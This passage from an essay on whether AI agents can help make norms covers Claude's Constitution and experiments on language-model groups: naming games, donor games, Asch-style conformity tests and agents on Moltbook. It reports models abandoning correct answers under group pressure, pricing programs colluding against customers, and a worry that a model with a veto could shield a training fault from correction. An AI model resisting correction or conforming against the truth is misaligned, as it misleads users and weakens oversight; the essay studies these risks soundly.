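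People care more about motives than this account allows. If the friend learned that the man had spent the evening in hospital with his daughter, the resentment would vanish, even though his absence had caused just as much trouble. Gogoshin accepts that people look into the reasons for wrongdoing but thinks they don't look very far. Even if that is right, it concerns who is responsible under the norms, not who gets to make them. By the standard of reliable compliance, a robot that never broke a Quaker rule would have been a better member than Benjamin Lay, whose disruptive protests helped turn the Quakers against slavery.

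Behdadi and Munthe would have the clinic ask how far to include the agent instead of what the agent is. The clinic would decide based on the value of the agent's work, the harm it might do, and how including it would affect the way people treat one another. It could sensibly let the agent propose changes to the waiting list but not make them. This is a good way to run a clinic, but questions about what the agent is still matter, because the risk of including it depends partly on whether it would give the same advice if nobody were checking.

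Deciding who may help make norms also raises a *demarcation problem*. A test strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some people who belong, and loosening it to include all of them may let in some machines. For example, if only those who can explain and defend a rule may help make it, a patient with advanced dementia has no part in deciding how her clinic treats her. But people and machines needn't qualify on the same ground. The patient should have a voice, perhaps through her daughter, because the rule affects her life, whereas a machine might have one because it detects things everyone else misses.

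Another proposal is to stop trying to build moral machines and instead domesticate AI agents, as people did dogs. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting him is wrong. It has no part in making the human rules it lives under. Its owner trains it and pays for the damage it does, and the authorities may ban an animal that nobody can make safe. People alone would likewise decide what AI agents may do, and would bear all responsibility for them. How strict the rules were would depend on the kind of agent, the setting, and how much people relied on it. The main argument for the proposal is that AI agents, unlike people, can't step back from a rule and ask whether it is a good one.

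Making people responsible for their AI agents is sensible, and one can support it without accepting the comparison with dogs. The comparison is weakest on norm-making, because a language model, unlike a dog, can tell its owner that a rule is unfair to someone else, suggest a better one, and say what is wrong with the owner's reply. It may do this without much understanding, but the owner would still be foolish not to consider its arguments.

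### Models that comment on their own rules

Someone *influences* a norm if it would have been different without her, as burglars influence the rules about locking up the clinic at night. She *has a say* in it if the others have to take account of what she puts forward because it comes from her. Dogs have had a great deal of influence on the rules of public parks without having a say in them. People can also have a say without much influence, like a councillor who loses every vote.

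Language models have begun to influence at least one set of rules for language models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic treats this constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with it. So models have contributed to the highest rules that govern Claude, a much larger part in making norms than the clinic's agent has had.

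It is harder to judge how much the models changed the document. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the models' contribution along with that of many people at Anthropic and outside it. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The models could have earned this credit by tidying some sentences or by persuading the human authors to drop a prohibition. To tell which, one would need to compare the models' comments with the drafts written before and after them. The models' objections would be more informative than their praise, because developers had already trained them to have roughly the values that the document describes.

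Even a large contribution from a model would give it influence but not a say, unless Anthropic were in some way bound to respond. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a modest commitment of this kind. Anthropic would ask both Askell and the latest version of its model Claude Opus about any change to the constitution, and would say so publicly if it overrode either of them. It could still make whatever changes it liked, but it would have to admit that it had overruled the model, and people could then ask why. Mowshowitz adds that later models will know about changes anyway, since the text they learn from will include so much discussion of the constitution.

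There is a good reason not to give a model a veto over its own rules. In Valentine's interview for W Magazine, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026), Askell said it was important for models to be very responsive to human oversight "right now". A model whose training had gone slightly wrong could use a veto to protect the fault from the people trying to correct it. That worry applies much less to a right to be consulted and get an answer, because a model could use this right to slow down a bad change but not to block a good one.

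The clinic could adopt the same arrangement for its waiting list. At first it would be hard to know whether the agent had a say or only alerted the manager to problems, because she might be writing her answers for the patients or the inspectors. The evidence would come from the times when she turned down a proposal. If she then felt she owed the agent a reason, and the agent could hold her to that reason the next time she changed the rule, the agent would have begun to take part in making norms.

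## What experiments with groups of language models show about norm-making

The manager largely decides whether the clinic's agent has a say in the rule for cancelled slots, so watching the two of them reveals little about what the agent could do among equals. To study this, researchers have put several language models together, usually copies of the same one, with no people involved. They observe which of the things people do with norms the models also do with one another: conforming to norms, applying, enforcing and contesting them, and helping to set new ones.

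### Finding norms without looking inside the agents

People who study animals met a similar problem earlier. If they define a norm by the psychology behind human norms, they can find norms in chimpanzees only where chimpanzees think like people. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that the same mistake would hide norms among machines, so they define a norm by what a group does. Three tests follow from their definition:

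1. Does the agents' behaviour converge?
2. Does the pattern disappear when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different outcomes?

The second test excludes patterns that the surroundings explain. If every animal in a dry valley drinks at the same pool, that may be because there is only one pool. For a group to keep a pattern going, its members must be able to affect one another. Each must also have a *stake*, something it cares about or acts as if it cares about, and the others must be able to improve or threaten it. (A pattern that outlasts the rewards and punishments still counts if the same group once kept it up that way, as with rules that people have internalised.)

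The third test excludes patterns that competition would force on any group. Firms trading between Chicago and New York paid for a cable that cut a message's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The firms were reacting to one another, but every market of that design leads firms to compete on speed in the same way. Sharecropping in India is not excluded, because a survey of over 300 villages found that nearly everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, yet villages with similar soil and rainfall divided it differently.

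These tests are easy to pass, and they don't involve morality. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulated market in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high and to punish undercutting with short price wars. The price they settled on varied across 1,000 runs. By this definition the programs probably had a norm, though they grasped nothing moral and the norm was bad for customers.

### The naming game

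In Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), a group of 24 agents running the same model plays a naming game. At each step the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name (in practice a letter) from a list of ten. If they choose the same letter, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent is instructed to collect as many points as it can and sees a record of its last five rounds, including its partners' choices.

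Suppose an agent thinks its partner will choose F with probability *p*. If it chooses F too, its average gain is

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50.

At the start, when all ten letters seem equally likely, any choice loses 35 points on average. If three of an agent's last five partners chose F and two chose J, and the agent takes them as typical, it can expect 40 points from F and 10 from J. The best choice is always the letter the agent thinks its next partner is most likely to choose, however small that letter's lead. Each agent that chooses this way makes the letter a little more common in other agents' encounters, so a small lead tends to grow.

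In a version of the experiment with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its first partner kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that hadn't matched switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Populations of each of the four models, three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on one shared letter. All but the oldest model did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also settled on a single letter.

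Anagnou and Salge conclude that using the winning letter is a norm. It passes the first test easily but the third less easily, because some letters won far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they regularly ended up with A.

The second test is more doubtful. Anagnou and Salge count it as passed because the agents could raise or lower one another's scores. But the test requires removing the scores and seeing whether the agents still converge, which they might. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention other experiments suggesting that language models can reach agreement without any incentive, provided the group isn't too large. If that happened here, the scores would explain very little, and the agents might just be repeating what they had recently seen.

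The agents also had no information that they belonged to a group. Their instructions described one partner and a game of 100 rounds. The five-year-olds who had worked out how to use a marble run told newcomers how "one must do it", but no agent in the naming game could have treated the letter F as a rule for everyone, because its instructions mentioned no players beyond the pair. The agents settled on a convention together in the sense that their individual choices produced one without anyone planning it for the group, as walkers make a path across a field.

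Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always chose one letter to populations that had agreed on the other. The share of these agents needed to make everyone else switch ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter they had to displace. Like Benjamin Lay, these agents were stubborn, but Lay gave the other Quakers reasons to condemn slavery. The agents in the majority switched because they kept encountering the other letter and losing points.

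### When every large group picks the same word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) that larger populations are more predictable. They kept the points and the five-round memory but used pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall", which limited each agent to 1,365 possible memories. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate populations of any size without running the models again.

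In small groups, luck matters. An early run of matches on one word can carry everybody along. As groups grow, luck evens out and slight leanings decide the result. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups to 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent. Above some threshold, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words and around ten thousand for another. (Large Llama populations never agreed at all on two of the eleven pairs.)

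A group of agents doesn't always favour the word that a single agent prefers. Llama agents on their own leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned the other way. The earlier experiment helps to explain how this can happen. Llama 3.1 agents had no initial preference between Q and M. After two failures in which an agent played M and then Q while its partners played Q and then M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q 45 per cent of the time. An unbiased agent would have produced equal figures. This bias appears only once agents have a history, so asking a single agent for its favourite letter would not reveal it.

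By the third test, these large populations have no norm. Anagnou and Salge call the result *social scaffolding*, because the agents influence one another, but always towards the same outcome. It seems odd that a few thousand extra agents could turn a norm into something else. The test also fits moral norms poorly. Every lasting society presumably forbids its members to kill one another at will. If no society could settle on anything else, the prohibition wouldn't count as a norm, although many people would name it first if asked for an example. Anagnou and Salge could point out that societies have differed over duels and executions, but the core of the rule is much less arbitrary than which side of the road to drive on.

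The third test is more useful for judging whether a particular group *made* its norm. In the large populations, the models' training effectively determined which word won, and nothing that happened during the game affected the result, so the group deserves little credit for the choice.

### Cooperation across generations

Many norms, unlike the choice between saying F and saying J, require people to give something up. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied such norms in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using a donor game played by twelve copies of a model. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half the agents decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but a donor always keeps more by giving nothing.

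No two agents meet twice, so generosity can benefit an agent only through its reputation. A donor sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what the receiver of that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After the game, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the next game. This continues for ten generations.

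Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs. GPT-4o agents became slightly less generous in all five, and in several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed. Small initial differences seem to have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

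The same model can therefore produce a generous society or a mean one, as the third test requires. Vallinder and Hughes also ran something close to the second test. When donors could see only one round back, they couldn't tell a mean partner from one who had refused to reward somebody else's meanness. Cooperation then increased less among Claude agents, and the modest gains among Gemini agents disappeared. There is better evidence here than in the naming game that the agents' reactions to one another kept the pattern going.

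Agents in this game also enforce norms. In another version, a donor could spend units to destroy twice as many of its partner's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06 per cent of encounters, and their groups did somewhat better than without it. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer. Agents can also punish those who enforce a rule. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents had instructions to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all of them cheated, and they punished those who punished cheating.

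The agents revised their strategies, but it is less clear how well they understood them. One strategy from Claude's tenth generation opens with a gift of 62 per cent, sets upper and lower limits for later gifts, and promises extra generosity in the final 14 per cent of rounds. No agent knew how many rounds there would be, so none could have applied that last rule. The agents also couldn't talk to one another during the donor game, so they couldn't object to a strategy or agree on a better one. And because their instructions were to finish with as many units as possible, a generous strategy is evidence of good play more than of concern for others, much as Kant's shopkeeper is honest because it pays.

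### Giving way to the majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but many went along with a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted this experiment for four families of small models. The researchers used factual questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, and told it that up to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer.

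Every model sometimes abandoned its correct answer, more often when it had initially been less confident. Llama 3 hardly changed its answer when the invented participants gave various wrong answers instead of the same one, so a crowded conversation alone didn't explain its errors. Adding one participant with a different wrong answer also reduced conformity in the models that had conformed most.

Newer models conform too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times, to measure how often it used each word. They then told it that the other participants had all picked a different word, and asked it to choose between that word and the one it had used most often.

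With ten such participants, the models chose the other word 49 percentage points more often if they sometimes used it anyway. The shift was 30 points for a word they had never used but that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could therefore move a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. For example, the agents might describe the clinic's ring-round as "brisk", then "efficient", then "fair", though the experiment did not test this.

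*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured the majority's influence on agents in groups of 20 to 500, using three models. It found that this influence stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the models' own leanings tended to matter less.

#### Being right and fitting in

People conform for at least two reasons, because they think the others know better or because they want the others' approval. These reasons are hard to separate with factual questions, so Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no correct answer. A model attends a meeting of twenty that must decide whether to display bananas or apples. Before voting, it reads in its instructions that, for example, it privately prefers apples and the colleagues it has asked prefer bananas.

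Four of six models conformed more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. Five conformed more often when the vote would count in their performance review, including GPT-5.1, which the named ballot alone had hardly affected. Most also conformed more to colleagues they would keep working with. Only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, never conformed. In another experiment, the models read about earlier meetings in which a large majority had sided with a colleague in a green shirt. Three of the six were then more likely to side with a different speaker if that speaker also wore green.

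Giving way on a question about fruit may just be polite. It would be more worrying if a model voted for a rule it privately judged cruel because its ballot was signed, and we can't tell from this experiment whether a model would do that. But anyone whose vote depends on who will see it is unlikely to do much to reform norms.

### Supplied and inherited stakes

None of these conformity experiments contains a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, because the other participants are lines of text that the model can't affect and that can't react to what it does. The experiments are still informative about stakes, because nobody offered the models any points. The instructions in Bito's meeting mention a performance review but don't say why it should matter. A language model has no career, so if it acts as though a bad review would hurt, it has presumably learned to do so from text written by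 people with careers.

Anagnou and Salge distinguish two sources of stakes. An experimenter *supplies* a stake by writing it into the instructions, as with the points in the naming game and the units in the donor game. It lasts only while those instructions are in the model's context. A model *inherits* a stake when training makes it act as if something matters, and the tendency persists across conversations. They call inherited stakes "emulated" because the model acts like people who have the stake but lacks the history that gave people the stake.

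The distinction matters because most results about norms among models depend on stakes the experimenter supplied. If agents lose 50 points for every mismatch, it isn't very surprising that they learn to match. Experiments on people often pay them too, but we already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory. An agent that buys supplies for a firm might have instructions to "get a good deal" and a trained habit of helping whoever it is talking to, including the supplier's agent. Neither has a score attached. The norms that thousands of such agents developed would depend on which they treated as more important.

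Researchers can partly trace where an inherited stake came from by comparing a model before and after developers train it as an assistant. Zhu and colleagues found that the assistant versions conformed less, with sharp drops for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the tendency to go along with a group comes from human writing and not from the later training. Anagnou and Salge accept that when developers reward models for answers people like, this could be called a way of maintaining a norm, but they point out that it happens during training, not within the group of agents where the behaviour later appears.

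A group of agents could build a real norm on an inherited stake. If agents that act as if approval matters could actually give and withhold it, all the conditions for the second test would be in place. Researchers would then have to look at what the agents did rather than what they wrote, because a language model may apologise for breaking a rule, promise to improve, and break it again. Like many human norms, a norm of this kind would rest on approval, which is a proxy for whatever moral reason there might be for the rule.

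### Telling a rule from a habit

Someone who joins a group has to work out which of its members' habits are rules. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. A newcomer, running on the small model Gemma 3 4B, tries to answer difficult exam questions. Two established agents can improve its answers by sharing their reasoning, but they do so only if its messages follow a rule it hasn't been told. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The experiment used 48 rules that no model could have learned in training, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because".

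Newcomers given only a record of recent debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the model used was a version of Claude Sonnet. They did much better when an added component studied how the others wrote and then edited the newcomers' messages to match, though results varied greatly with the type of rule and the model doing the editing.

The researchers then gave individual members harmless habits. In one group, the rule was to include a particular symbol, and members had habits such as using a triangle or the word "velmish". The component concluded that every message must contain all of them. In general, newcomers that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits. This happened even when the component compared messages that had received a reply with messages that hadn't.

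Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying leaves them worse off. To test whether language models would too, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers kept copying, ran out of room, and got worse at both answering the questions and following the rule. For Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following rules, both scores fell by more than half.

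A silent refusal gives a newcomer very little to learn from, and people might struggle with some of these rules too. But each habit belonged to one member, so in principle the newcomer could have compared the two members and kept what they had in common. It could also have dropped one feature at a time and checked whether the members still answered. The failure matters for every later step in norm-making. An agent that can't tell a rule from a habit will have trouble applying the rule to a new case. If it wanted to object to a rule, it might object to a member's habit of writing sonnets instead.

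### Agents in the open

Moltbook, a site like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. It lets researchers observe agents outside the laboratory, although *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions continuing doubts about whether everyone posting there is an agent.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 accounts through the site's first month. Using a language model as judge, they found recognisable local styles of posting in about two-thirds of the 189 larger communities they examined. They also found what looks like enforcement of norms. Agents had begun flooding the site with machine-readable messages for trading a digital token, and on 9 February these made up 96 per cent of all posts. In communities unrelated to tokens, Feng and colleagues collected 886 different posts discussing the flood. About a third were complaints,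 such as one that "every other post" was spam.

That is only 305 complaints about nearly 600,000 token posts, and complaining is a weak form of enforcement unless it changes somebody's behaviour. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that when an agent posted instructions for others to carry out, the replies were more likely to invoke norms if the instructions were risky. Some of the agents replying may have been responding to the harm that the instructions could do, but they may equally have been repeating warnings that their developers had trained them to give.

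Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, are much more sceptical. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments they studied had a downvote. About 65 per cent of the comments on posts had no argumentative connection to the post, and outright disagreement accounted for 0.01 per cent. More than nine in ten authors never returned to a discussion they had started, whereas people on Reddit return to theirs about a third of the time and often downvote.

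Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the agents' behaviour to a file of instructions on the site's server. By default, an agent fetches this file every thirty minutes and works through it as a checklist. When the site changed its hard limits, behaviour changed at once. General advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no effect until it became a step on the checklist. So the site's operators wrote the norms that best explain what these agents do.

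Both findings can be true, since a few hundred agents can object to spam while over a hundred thousand others ignore one another. But the objectors took the rule against spam for granted and complained when other agents broke it, as Mr Hale does when he points a queue-jumper to the back of the room. The patient who came by bus questioned the rule itself when she said that the queue was unfair.

### Whether any agents have contested a norm

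None of these studies shows agents objecting on moral grounds to a rule that applies to them. In the naming game, agents have nothing to object to, since every letter is as good as any other. The donor game involves something like fairness, but its agents can only give, withhold or punish, and are instructed to care about their own units.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to norm-making. Three models discussed a moral dilemma over several rounds, and each then reflected on it privately. After the discussion, the models were more willing to break a moral norm for a better overall result. They were arguing about whether a norm should hold, but only in a single hypothetical case, and their decisions would not bind them afterwards. The shift could also be partly conformity, since models give way to one another even on non-moral topics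 such as fruit.

A better experiment would give a group of agents a rule that benefits most of them and hurts somebody. Several copies of the clinic's agent could earn points for filling cancelled slots quickly by phone, and could read Mr Hale's record. Researchers could see whether any copy objects when doing so loses it points and the others accept the rule, and whether its reasons persuade them to change the rule. A second run in which Mr Hale could take calls through a relay service would help show whether a copy that objected was responding to his exclusion.
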